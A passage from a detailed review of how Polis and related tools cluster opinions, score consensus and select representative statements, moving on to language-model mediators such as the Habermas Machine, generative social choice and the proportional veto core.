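In a live conversation, each update starts from the previous one's axes, centres and count of how often the current K has scored best, so the groups on the final map depend partly on the order in which votes arrived and on when the software ran. Small and colleagues chose this design for speed and stability. The data that Polis publishes include only the final state, so nobody can retrace the earlier updates. Gelauff tried to recover the reported groups from the published votes and couldn't do so in any meaningful way, though he also found several bugs in the code that may have contributed.

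He then tested how much the history affects the number of groups. He took the final votes of 112 conversations and chose K again from the same range that Polis allows, without using any earlier state.

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed from the final votes (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

The two numbers matched in 70 of the 112 conversations. The recomputation gave more groups in 33 and fewer in 9. Chance doesn't seem to explain the mismatches, because Gelauff got identical groups 97.8% of the time when he varied the random starting point for PCA in 180 conversations. The recomputation may have given more groups more often because many conversations begin with too few people for more than two groups, and the rule about winning four times in a row then slows any change. Gelauff didn't test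 this explanation separately.

Gelauff doesn't claim that Polis got the number of groups wrong in 42 conversations. To show that, he would need an independent way of knowing how many groups there were. Another researcher can check the recomputed number because it depends only on the final votes. But it relies on the same filled cells, the same flat map and the same range of two to five groups, and k-means can settle on a poor division even from a fresh start.

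There may also be no true number of groups. If opinions vary gradually, two groups and four groups are both simplifications, and the better one depends on what the convener wants to know. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* page, there is no one "right way" to detect them. A high silhouette score shows that people are close together on the map, but they may not share a moral outlook. For example, Ana may want factory farms banned to protect animals, and Cleo to protect rivers.

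The test does weaken the case for reporting the number of groups as a finding about the public, because in more than a third of these conversations a defensible change in the computation gave a different number.

### Fair maps and fair groups

Grossi's criticism would apply even if the computation were perfectly reproducible. PCA and k-means both minimise total error over all participants, and a method can keep that total low by representing most people well and a few badly. He argues that a summary meant to support democratic deliberation should represent its participants fairly, as a parliament should, and that it isn't obvious that either method does.

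The first method, k-means, can hide a small minority inside a larger group. Suppose 105 people are spread along a line, with 50 at position 0, 50 at position 4 and five at position 10. If asked for two groups, k-means puts the 50 people at position 0 in one and everyone else in the other. The centre of the mixed group is at about 4.5, so the five people at position 10 are about 5.5 away from the point meant to represent them. Someone reading a profile of that group would learn almost nothing about those five people's views.

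How participants are grouped also affects Polis's group-informed consensus score, which multiplies the agreement rates of all the groups. A minority with its own group can lower the score of a statement it rejects, while five people in a group of 55 have little effect on it.

Grossi therefore proposes fair clustering as a research problem: finding groups that fairly represent participants' attitudes when many votes are missing. He points to existing algorithms with fairer objectives but doesn't say which one a platform should adopt. A platform could minimise the largest distance between any person and their group's centre, instead of the total distance. In the example, this would give the five people their own group and leave nobody more than 2 away from a centre, but it would also merge two camps of 50 who disagree with each other. By a proportional standard, five people out of 105 are too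 few to claim one of only two groups. Each of these rules is fair in some sense, so a platform that adopts one is making a moral choice about whom the summary should serve.

Fair dimensionality reduction is the corresponding problem for the map. A statement that divides people evenly contributes far more variation than one on which a small minority disagrees with everyone else. If everyone votes and nobody passes, the variance of a statement is 4p(1 − p), where p is the share who agree. This is 1 when people split evenly and 0.19 when 5% disagree with the rest. The axes therefore tend to reflect the evenly divided issues, and the map may not distinguish a minority whose distinctive view concerns something else. Grossi suggests finding the map that loses the least information among those that meet some guarantee of fairness or representation. He doesn't specify the guarantee or test how much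 it would change the maps of real conversations.

### Newer software

The Computational Democracy Project defends k-means as predictable and easy to interpret, but admits that it can find only a limited range of patterns. According to the EPFL page, k-means works best when clusters are round and similar in size. In one of the page's examples, a large cluster absorbs a small, dense one. A small minority with a firm shared view might form a similar dense cluster on an opinion map.

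*Red Dwarf*, an open-source Python library, lets researchers run the classic Polis steps on the raw votes of any conversation, or replace some of those steps with other methods. PaCMAP and LocalMAP draw the map without requiring it to be a flat plane through the data, and aim to keep people with similar votes close together. HDBSCAN finds groups by looking for areas where people are densely packed. The number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance, and people who fit nowhere can be left without a group. This would avoid forcing the five people in the earlier example into a group that doesn't suit them, but a report that lists only groups might then omit them.

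According to Gelauff, *Red Dwarf* now computes the groups for Agora and Voxit (used in Finland), which are both modelled on Polis, so findings about Polis's own software may not apply to them. Running the classic steps on the final votes makes a result easier to check, but it doesn't recover the groups that Polis showed during the conversation, because the history needed to reconstruct them is still missing.

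Gelauff advises conveners to wait until voting has closed, clean the data and run their own analysis. One possible source of error is that the published files still include votes on rejected statements (about 181,000 votes in his collection), which Polis sets to zero before it computes the groups. Another is that Polis's database stores agree as −1 and disagree as +1, while the published files do the reverse. Someone who confuses the two codings would find the same groups but attribute to each the opposite of its members' views.

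The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* page notes that a convener could also define groups without a clustering algorithm, using people's answers to a few hand-picked statements. In the example, the convener might compare those who think killing animals for food is wrong with those who don't. Everyone could then see what the groups meant and argue about whether it was the right comparison. But Cleo and Finn never voted on that statement, so the convener would have to make sure every participant saw it.

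## How consensus is scored, and other ways to choose statements

A Polis conversation can produce hundreds of statements, but few people who read the results will look at more than about a dozen. The rule for picking those statements strongly affects what the public seems to think. Polis uses two formulas that depend on the opinion groups. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, some of which don't need groups.

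### Group-informed consensus

Ranking statements by the share of all participants who agree, the obvious way to find common ground, can leave a large minority unrepresented. *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, by Daniel Halpern and colleagues at Harvard, explains that if 51% of participants agree with one batch of statements and the other 49% agree with a different batch, the top of the list will contain only the first batch.

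Group-informed consensus is meant to prevent this. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* page defines it in two steps. For each opinion group, Polis estimates the chance that a random member agrees with the statement:

**p = (A + 1) / (V + 2)**

Here A is the number of agree votes the group cast on the statement, and V is the total number of votes it cast on the statement. The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate, as in the routing formula. Polis then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagree vote does.

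Suppose there are three groups. "Factory farms should be illegal" has the support of 90%, 90% and 20% of them, and "Inspectors should visit farms unannounced" has the support of 70% of each. Leaving out the small correction from the 1 and 2, the scores are:

- Factory farms: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.16
- Inspectors: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34

Group size does not affect the score. If the third group had only a tenth of the participants, 83% of all participants would support the ban and 70% the inspections, but the inspections would still score twice as high. The makers intend this, because they want a small, united group to be able to keep a statement off the list.

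The added 1 and 2 weaken this veto when few members of a group have voted. If three members vote and all disagree, the group's estimate is 1/5, but if 300 vote and all disagree, it is 1/302.

Scores also shrink as the number of groups grows. A statement with 70% support in every group scores 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five. A score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the number of groups, which makes scores unsuitable for comparing conversations or applying a fixed cut-off. Taking the square root for two groups, the cube root for three and so on would give this statement 0.7 every time, without changing the ranking within a conversation.

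A more serious problem is that a different clustering can change the ranking. Suppose the three groups are equal in size and the software merges the second and third. Support for the ban in the merged group is 55%, so the ban scores 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, while the inspections score 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The ban is now narrowly ahead, although no votes have changed. If the third group were half the size of the others, the ban would lead by 0.60 to 0.49.

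The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the measure can vary significantly with the choice of groups. Gelauff got a different number of groups in 42 of 112 conversations just by restarting the computation, so a restart would probably also have changed some published lists of consensus statements. He doesn't report how many.

### Community Notes and other bridging scores

Researchers call methods that favour agreement across a divide "bridging" methods. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler bridging score, the lowest agreement rate in any group. It gives the ban 0.2 and the inspections 0.7, and it doesn't shrink just because groups are added. But it counts only the least favourable group, so a statement with 20% support in every group would score the same as the ban.

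Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is probably the most familiar use of bridging. Users write short notes that add context to a post, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) groups Community Notes with Polis and Remesh. Remesh looks for agreement between groups defined in advance, while Polis and Community Notes learn the divide from the votes.

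As Gelauff notes, Community Notes scores contributions on a "latent space", a scale that the software infers from the ratings, instead of sorting people into separate groups. Roughly, the software gives each rater and each note a position and works out how much of a note's support those positions explain. A note gets little credit for support that the positions explain, as when all its supporters are at one end. It scores well when people at both ends find it helpful, because their positions can't explain that support.

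This avoids the problem of two groups becoming three, but the result still depends on which divide the software finds. Community Notes also has a different purpose, which is to decide whether to show a note beside a post. If only one side finds a note helpful, leaving it out may be sensible. But a summary of moral opinion would be misleading if it left out every view held by only one side.

Revel and colleagues illustrate the danger with fans of two basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks. If the only posts both sides like are about Kadeem Allen, who has been on both teams, a bridging score could fill the page with posts about him. They also think it plausible that bridging makes moderate comments more visible and people with more ideological views less visible.

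### Statements typical of one group

Polis partly makes up for this by listing the statements that set each group apart. The Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments* page calls the measure "representativeness". It compares how likely people inside and outside the group are to cast a given vote:

**R = p(inside) / p(outside)**

Both estimates add 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator, and both can be calculated for agree, disagree or pass votes. Suppose each of the three groups has 100 members, and everyone votes either agree or disagree. In the third group, 80 people disagree with banning factory farms, which gives 81/102, or 0.79. In the other two groups combined, 20 of 200 people disagree, which gives 21/202, or 0.10. The ratio of the two estimates, R, is about 7.6, so disagreeing with the ban is highly typical of the third group. For agreeing with the inspections,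 R is about 1 in every group.

A high ratio can come from very little evidence. If two people in a group agree and two people outside it disagree, R is 3. Polis therefore multiplies R by the result of a statistical test of whether the two proportions really differ. Its makers call the product a "mashup number".

R measures how unusual a view is. Like the opinion map, it therefore leaves out views that everyone shares, even those a group's members care about most. Someone who read only the typical statements would think the groups had less in common than they do.

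The measure also does not check whether a group's typical statements are consistent, so the statements Polis chooses for one group may contradict each other, as Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024) point out in *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*.

### Choosing a set that represents everyone

Both of Polis's formulas score each statement separately, so ten high-scoring statements might all make the same point, and some participants might agree with none of them. The alternative is to score the set as a whole.

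Halpern and colleagues compare choosing statements to electing a committee. The statements are the candidates, an agree vote is an approval, and the summary is a committee with k seats. If there are n participants, a group of n/k with something in common is large enough to deserve a seat. *Justified representation* therefore requires that whenever at least n/k people all agree with the same statement, at least one of them agrees with a statement in the chosen set.

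For example, suppose twelve people vote on five statements and the convener wants to publish three:

1. "Factory farms should be illegal."
2. "Packaging should show how the animal lived."
3. "Schools should serve less meat."
4. "What people eat is nobody else's business."
5. "Killing insects is as wrong as killing cows."

Seven people agree only with statements 1, 2 and 3, four agree only with statement 4, and one agrees only with statement 5. With 12 people and three statements to select, n/k is 4, so the group of four is just large enough to deserve a statement it agrees with.

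Grossi compares two ways of scoring a set. *Harmonic scoring* gives a participant 1 point for the first statement in the set that they agree with, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on. *Coverage scoring* gives them 1 point if they agree with at least one statement in the set, and no more points for agreeing with others.

| Set | Total agree votes | Harmonic score | Coverage score | Justified representation? |
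|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | **21** | 12.8 | 7 | No |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 | **14.5** | 11 | Yes |
| 1, 4, 5 | 12 | 12 | **12** | Yes |

Counting agree votes gives the majority all three places. Harmonic scoring gives the majority two places and the group of four one, which is roughly proportional. Coverage scoring gives each view one place, including the one held by a single person.

Which is better depends on what the summary is for. A minister who read the coverage set might think the three views were equally common, so harmonic scoring seems safer for reporting what the public thinks. But if people are going to discuss the statements, an unusual view may be more useful than another statement of the majority view. Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025) defend coverage partly on this ground in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, and add that participants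 may trust a process more if they can see their own input in the result.

A simple method approximately maximizes coverage. The software picks the statement that the most people agree with, sets those people aside, picks the statement that the most remaining people agree with, and repeats this until it has k statements. This always achieves justified representation. Suppose n/k of the n participants agreed on some statement but agreed with none of the k picks. Their statement was available in every round, so each pick must have covered at least n/k new people. Together the picks would have covered all n participants, including this group, which contradicts the assumption.

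Justified representation is a weak condition, because it counts a whole group as represented if just one member agrees with a chosen statement. If one of the four people who agree with statement 4 also agreed with statement 1, the set 1, 2, 3 would pass, even though the other three agreed with nothing in it. Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues (2026) study stricter versions in *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*. One requires every member of such a group to agree with something in the set. Another requires the set to include a statement that the whole group agrees with. Neither is always possible, since more groups can qualify than the set has places, but in their experiments, sets that met the first, milder version often existed.

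These methods choose among the statements people have submitted, though *Generative Social Choice* (2023) extends the idea to newly generated ones.

### When most votes are missing

The example assumed that everyone voted on every statement, but in one Taiwanese conversation about ride-sharing, participants voted on an average of 10.57 of the 197 statements.

Suppose half the participants agree only with statement 1 and the other half agree only with statements 2 and 3. All three statements have 50% support, so the totals don't show that a set of two must include statement 1 to represent everyone. The software can detect this only if some people vote on two of the three, because their votes show which statements have the same supporters. With 197 statements, there are 19,306 pairs to check. Choosing a larger set may require data on how support for three or more statements overlaps.

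Halpern and colleagues prove that this makes it impractical to decide in advance who will vote on what. For some set sizes, the number of voters needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. At that rate, doubling the number of statements would multiply the number of voters by 2,048.

The proposed solution is adaptive, using early votes to decide what to ask later participants. The number of voters needed then grows only slightly faster than the number of statements. But to choose five of 197 statements with 95% confidence, at 20 votes per person, the guarantee still requires more than four billion voters.

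Real conversations are much easier than the worst case. Halpern and colleagues tried their methods on 13 Polis datasets, with 87 to 1,000 voters and 31 to 1,719 statements, choosing sets of five, seven and ten statements. Passing their test guarantees a stronger form of justified representation, in which larger groups with more in common get more representation. Their best adaptive method passed in 83% of cases, using 20 votes per person. Picking the statements with the most agree votes failed in 38% of cases, even though that method had everyone's votes on every statement.

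The simulation required complete data, so the researchers predicted the missing votes. They also removed statements with more than 60% support, because including them would have made representation too easy. The result therefore applies to contested statements, and a real summary that included the popular ones would leave fewer people out.

Halpern and colleagues tested ways of choosing ten comments from 2,135 on Reddit, using combined votes from a general politics forum and a conservative one. When they chose the comments with the most approvals, about a quarter of voters approved of at most one of the ten. Their proportional method, also using all the votes, reduced this share to less than a tenth.

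Lindeboom and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for coverage. If the platform decides all its questions in advance, the number of votes required grows with the square of the number of statements. In Polis data, the number of statements grows roughly in proportion to the number of participants, so this saves no votes compared with asking everyone about every statement. An adaptive method needs far fewer votes and gets close to 63% of the best possible coverage, the most any fast method can guarantee.

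Their formula requires about 685 voters per statement in each of five rounds to guarantee nine-tenths of that with 95% confidence, again for five of 197 statements. The median statement in Gelauff's collection had about 79 votes in total. The requirement rises steeply if people sometimes press the wrong button, and with even a small error rate, the platform may need about as many votes as if everyone had voted on everything. On real Polis data, however, the methods did considerably better than this, even when votes were incomplete and inaccurate.

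To use an adaptive method, Polis would have to change how it chooses which statements to show each participant. Its current method already adapts to earlier votes, but for other purposes. Halpern and colleagues suggest letting the current method and the new one each choose some of the statements.

### Representation in ranked comments

Revel and colleagues tested whether representing everyone means showing worse comments, using two Remesh sessions about campus protests, each with about 300 participants. For each of ten questions, they chose eight comments using one of three scores: the number of approvals, the lowest approval rate among left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants, or a text classifier's rating for qualities such as respect and reasoning. They then chose again, requiring justified representation.

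| Score | Questions where the set met the condition anyway | Participants who approved of nothing, before → after | Total score before ÷ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 30% | 18% → 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval rate | 50% | 15% → 4% | 1.06 |
| Text classifier | 100% | 4% → 2% | 1.18 |

The second row matters most for Polis because that row uses a bridging score. Choosing comments that the left, centre and right could all accept still gave 15% of people nothing they approved of. Requiring representation fixed most of this and lowered the total score by only about 6%. In theory, the score could have fallen to an eighth. The drop was small here because one or two comments were always enough to meet the requirement, leaving at least six places to fill by score alone.

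The classifier's sets already met the condition, so most of the 1.18 was an unnecessary loss caused by the method, and a platform could avoid it by checking the sets first. The classifier also left fewer people out than the bridging score did, which surprised Revel and colleagues. They suggest that respectful, well-reasoned comments appeal to more kinds of people than the three political groups. They also suggest that Remesh's predictions may simply favour longer comments.

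Those predictions are a weakness of the whole experiment. Participants had voted on only a few comments each, so Remesh's software predicted their other votes. Its predictions are reportedly correct 75 to 80% of the time, so some people counted as represented may not be. Revel and colleagues also reranked old comments without showing the new lists to anyone, so they couldn't observe how users would react.

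### What participants think of the summaries

In *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, a master's thesis at MIT, Venkat (2024) asked a nationally representative sample to judge how well different summaries represented their concerns. The randomised controlled trial compared Polis's summary with one from a social-choice method, which aims to represent all perspectives, and one from an argumentation method, which aims to keep each perspective consistent. The social-choice summary consistently did better than Polis's.

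This is useful evidence because the alternative could have been fairer in theory without anyone noticing. But the trial measured what social-choice methods are designed to achieve, not whether policymakers learn more from such a summary. A set of statements that gives everyone something to agree with may not show policymakers what the groups have in common. Venkat also concludes that the method needs more theoretical work before it fully suits real conversations.

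The argumentation approach also takes account of what the statements mean. In the version by Bernreiter and colleagues, somebody first marks which statements conflict. The software then finds viewpoints, which are sets of statements that don't conflict with one another and that include an answer to every objection from outside the set. Finally, it picks a few viewpoints that together match people's votes as well as possible.

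They demonstrate it on eight statements from a Polis conversation about Canadian electoral reform. Seven voters had agreed both that the existing system makes governance more stable and that proportional representation would make policies last longer. Bernreiter and colleagues had marked these two statements as conflicting, so no viewpoint could contain everything those voters agreed with. A person seeking reflective equilibrium would want to know about this sort of tension.

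But whether the two claims conflict is debatable, because a government can be stable for four years and still have its policies reversed by the next one. Whoever marks the conflicts therefore has to make substantive judgements about the topic, and a conversation with hundreds of statements would require many of them.

### Whether agreement on statements is consensus

All of these methods start from votes on separate statements, and some critics doubt that such votes can amount to a consensus. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026), an anthropological study, quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city. His association tried Polis once and gave it up. Polis had reported consensus, but he saw "no substantive connections between the statements" and thought the word didn't apply.

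Connor argues that Polis's makers have redefined consensus, from something people achieve by talking to one another to an existing pattern that software can find. She warns of "illusions of consensus", where a group appears to agree but the agreement has too little substance to act on.

A list of consensus statements can describe a package that no participant would accept. If 70% of people agree with each of three statements, as few as 10% may agree with all three, and with four statements it may be nobody. The vote matrix can show whether this has happened only if enough people voted on the whole list. Someone who votes on a random 15% of the statements, the median share in Gelauff's open-ended conversations, has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of voting on all four statements in a given set.

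Connor's complaint about vagueness applies more narrowly, to statements that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote in an experiment by Polis's makers. They gave Claude material from a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, but nobody there voted on the statements it wrote. In one, Claude wrote that everyone wants a "safe, supportive, and thriving community".

The statements that residents wrote and agreed with most were much more specific. Residents voted 612 to 29 for better traffic flow, especially on Scottsville Road, and 509 to 23 for officials with connections to a project to abstain from voting on it. These results show that people can agree on something concrete in Polis. Connor ranks the statements by the ratio of agree to disagree votes among all participants, though, so they aren't necessarily the ones with the highest group-informed consensus.

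Colin Megill, one of the makers, defended the design in a 2022 discussion that Connor transcribes. He pointed out that most people on social media read and never write, because writing takes effort, but voting takes almost no effort, so everyone can take part. That is a good reason to collect votes, but it doesn't show that the result is a consensus.

Nobody from the Computational Democracy Project responded when Connor tried to contact them. The project's older and very short page, *Criticisms of the Methodology*, says that observers have "reasonably asked" whether Polis is for surveying a population or for developing consensus, and it leaves the answer to future discussion. Elsewhere, the project recommends Polis for the early and middle stages of a process but not for the end, because Polis can't "affix a stamp of approval". For that, it suggests a referendum where one is available. In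 giving this advice, the project concedes much of what de la Rive Box was saying, and the advice is hard to reconcile with calling the score "consensus".

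## Language models that write group statements

The methods described so far choose among submitted statements, so they miss the best common statement if nobody wrote it. Suppose half the participants agree only with "Factory farms should be illegal" and the other half only with "What people eat is nobody else's business." Many people in both halves might accept "Farms should have to meet strict welfare rules, and people should be free to eat meat from any farm that does." But Polis can't find that statement unless someone submits it.

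*Generative Social Choice*, by Sara Fish and colleagues, cites the 2016 Brexit referendum as a real case in which voters could only choose to stay in the European Union or leave it, even if a compromise would have had more support. To find such a compromise, software has to write new statements and estimate who would agree with them, since nobody has voted on them yet. Language models can do both, though they make mistakes.

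### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built and tested at Google DeepMind. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. It is an AI mediator, which means that it reads participants' opinions and drafts statements the group might endorse. A group of about five people takes roughly 15 minutes to deal with one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

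1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion in private. Most people give reasons, and the average opinion is 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. Participants rank several of these winners, and the same voting rule picks one for the group.
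6. Each participant writes a critique of that statement. The models produce revised versions, and the group votes again.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft wins, and if none does, a further calculation picks the winner. The team chose this type of rule because it prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that each simulated election has 16 drafts and that participants see the winners of four elections. The models therefore discard 60 of the 64 drafts before any participant reads them.

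Unlike Polis, this process lets people explain what is wrong with a statement, and the explanation can change the text. But participants still don't talk to each other, and they learn about one another's views only through the group statements.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. Most came from an online recruitment platform and were not a representative sample.

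To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the humans' 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

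This is a modest advantage over amateur mediators. The comparison covers only the first round, because they had no chance to revise their statements after hearing critiques.

The critiques seem to help. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68% of the time. People might prefer whatever they have worked on longer, so the team ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher than those that didn't.

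The team also measured whether groups became less divided, using the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue. A group split three to two scores 20, and a group split four to one scores 60. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. Moving from the first split to the second takes one person changing sides, so the average gain equals about one such change in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

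In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups did not become more united. This suggests that mediation does more to bring people together than just reading others' opinions. A human mediator may work too, because groups also seemed to converge when they preferred a statement written by one.

Convergence can come at the minority's expense. The researchers represented each text's position numerically to estimate how much weight the group statements gave to minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so they gained influence by writing critiques. However, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

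Finally, the team ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. There was some evidence that views shifted in a common direction on five of them. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Citizens' assemblies usually include expert testimony and fact-finding, but this one had neither, so participants had little chance to correct factual errors.

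### Criticism and the 2026 paper

Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Volpe adds that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be structured to end in consensus. The paper also summarises Palomo Hernández's objection that the system's goal, training data and voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for.

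In January 2026, the DeepMind team followed up with *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which reports no new experiment but explains the machine's purpose in more detail. The team uses "common ground" to mean claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe them. A group statement can therefore record agreement on one point and disagreement on another. This partly answers Volpe, but it also makes endorsing a group statement weaker evidence of a person's moral judgement than it may seem.

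The 2026 paper also explains how the machine could treat people unfairly even if the voting rule is fair. The model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and their simulated votes would then misrepresent them. One remedy would be to show people their predicted rankings and let them correct mistakes. The model that writes the drafts had no mechanism to make them diverse, so a participant's preferred compromise might never appear. People could also misstate their opinions to shift the statement in their favour, and the team doesn't yet know how well that would work.

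The team tested groups of no more than five, which a human mediator can also handle. Current models can take in thousands of opinions at once, but a statement that a thousand people would all approve might be short and bland. It would also be hard to check that the model hadn't invented some of the opinions behind it. The team suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time until one remains. People could inspect the statements at every stage. But someone whose view is shared by one person in ten would often be the only person at their table who holds it, and if the table's statement left that view out, it would not reach the later stages. Nobody has yet tested whether this happens.

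Many people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The DeepMind paper also acknowledges that people who never meet have little chance to build trust, which may matter when they have to carry out a decision together.

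### Generative social choice

The Habermas Machine tries to write one statement for everyone. Fish and colleagues instead want a short list in which different statements represent different people, and they want to prove that the list is fair. They do this by asking a language model two kinds of question, which they call queries:

- A *discriminative query* asks what rating person i would give statement α. The answer is written uᵢ(α).
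- A *generative query* asks for a new statement that a given number of people, r, in a given set would all rate as highly as possible. If r is 1, the statement can suit one person perfectly. If r is the whole set, it has to be acceptable to everyone.

To produce a list of k statements for n participants, the software prompts a language model for the statement that n/k people would rate most highly. It assigns that statement to the n/k people who like it best, removes those people from the pool, and repeats the process with everyone else. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

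The list this produces satisfies *balanced justified representation*, a relative of the justified representation condition used for choosing among submitted statements. Let ω(i) be the statement matched to person i, with about n/k people matched to each statement. The list is fair in this sense if there is no group S, statement α and rating θ such that

**|S| ≥ n/k, and uᵢ(α) ≥ θ > uᵢ(ω(i)) for everyone in S**

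Suppose a group is big enough to deserve a statement, and all its members would rate some possible statement at θ or higher, even one that nobody has written. Then at least one member must be matched with a statement they rate at θ or higher. The matching also keeps the list in proportion, so a view held by one person in ten can't take up half of it.

To prove this, suppose such a group existed, and consider the first of its members whom the software matched to a statement. No one in the group had been matched before then, so the software could have found a statement that n/k people would rate at θ or higher. It picks the best statement available, so everyone matched to the one it picked must rate that statement at θ or higher. This includes the group's first matched member, which contradicts the assumption.

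This guarantee assumes that the model answers every query perfectly. To test a real model, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents about abortion in August 2024. Participants explained their views at length and rated five example statements. When the researchers hid one rating and had GPT-4o predict it, the model was off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o was also bad at finding groups of people who might agree, so the researchers found the groups with a clustering method and had the model write a statement for each one.

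The researchers then showed the resulting five statements to 100 new people and matched 20 people to each. Of the 100 people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The researchers also tried a simpler method, giving GPT-4o everyone's answers and asking for five representative statements, and 78 people gave those ratings. With 100 people, a difference of six could easily be chance. The more elaborate method looked somewhat better on fairness. At most five people would all have been better served by the same statement from the simpler method's list, while up to nine would all have been better served by the same statement from the elaborate method's list. A group of 20 would have been needed to violate the fairness condition in either case.

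Three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice, roughly in line with national polls. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that a list can satisfy balanced justified representation and still repeat itself. Repetition is reasonable if the aim is to show how common each view is, but it leaves less room for unusual views.

### A word limit and a guarantee that allows for errors

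In 2025, Niclas Boehmer, Sara Fish and Ariel Procaccia published a successor to *Generative Social Choice*, subtitled "The Next Generation". It limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements, and gives each person an equal share of the words. With 41 people and 164 words, each person's share is four words, so a 40-word statement needs ten supporters. A large group can use its combined share for one detailed statement or several short ones.

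The successor paper also gives a weaker guarantee that holds when the model makes mistakes. If the model finds statements with only 80% of the best possible support, a group has to be 25% larger than usual before the guarantee protects it. If predicted ratings can be off by one point in either direction, a group may be up to two points worse off than the original guarantee allows. The paper proves that no method can avoid this second loss.

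The method was tested on drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from the Bowling Green conversation on Polis. On the Bowling Green comments, its lists averaged 3.54 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.06 for a single prompt to GPT-4o. However, the ratings came from GPT-4o rather than the participants. GPT-4o rated the lists using a different prompt from the one it used to build them, and its answers to the two prompts agreed rather weakly. At least one of the prompts must therefore often misjudge what people think, which makes the comparison less convincing than the abortion pilot.

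### Giving every minority a veto

When a group needs a single statement, minorities can't each have their own. Chooi and colleagues argue that the Schulze method is a poor way to choose that statement because it lets a majority decide the outcome alone. If 51% of people prefer a statement to every alternative, it wins even if the other 49% rank it last.

Their alternative is the *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group of people, T, can block a statement if there is a large enough set of alternatives, S, that all of them prefer to it:

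**μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε**

Here |T|/n is the group's share of the n participants, μ(S) is the share of all possible statements that are in S, and ε is a small tolerance. With ε at zero, 30% of participants can block a statement if they all prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than 70% of all possible statements. The smaller the group, the more alternatives it has to agree on. The core consists of the statements that no group can block. In the example with the Schulze method, the 49% could block the majority's statement because they prefer every other statement to it.

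Unlike Polis's group-informed consensus, the veto core protects every possible group and needs no clustering.

The method of Chooi and colleagues defines "all possible statements" as whatever a chosen language model would write, weighted by how often it would write it. Suppose a model usually writes neutral summaries but insults a minority 1% of the time. The minority prefers the other 99% of statements, so even a small group can block the insult. If the model wrote insults most of the time, the minority would have few acceptable alternatives, and blocking would be much harder. The choice of model therefore affects how much power each group has. One way to limit this effect is to pick participants at random and have the model write a statement from each one's point of view.

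To find a statement in the core, the software draws a sample of statements, then repeatedly picks a random participant and removes the statement that person likes least, until one is left. The number of statements required doesn't depend on the size of the population, but it grows roughly with 1/ε². For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires almost 10,800 statements. If people could compare only two statements at a time, this would take about 58 million comparisons. No method can do fundamentally better in the worst case, so in practice a convener would have to use a smaller sample without the guarantee or let a model predict people's choices.

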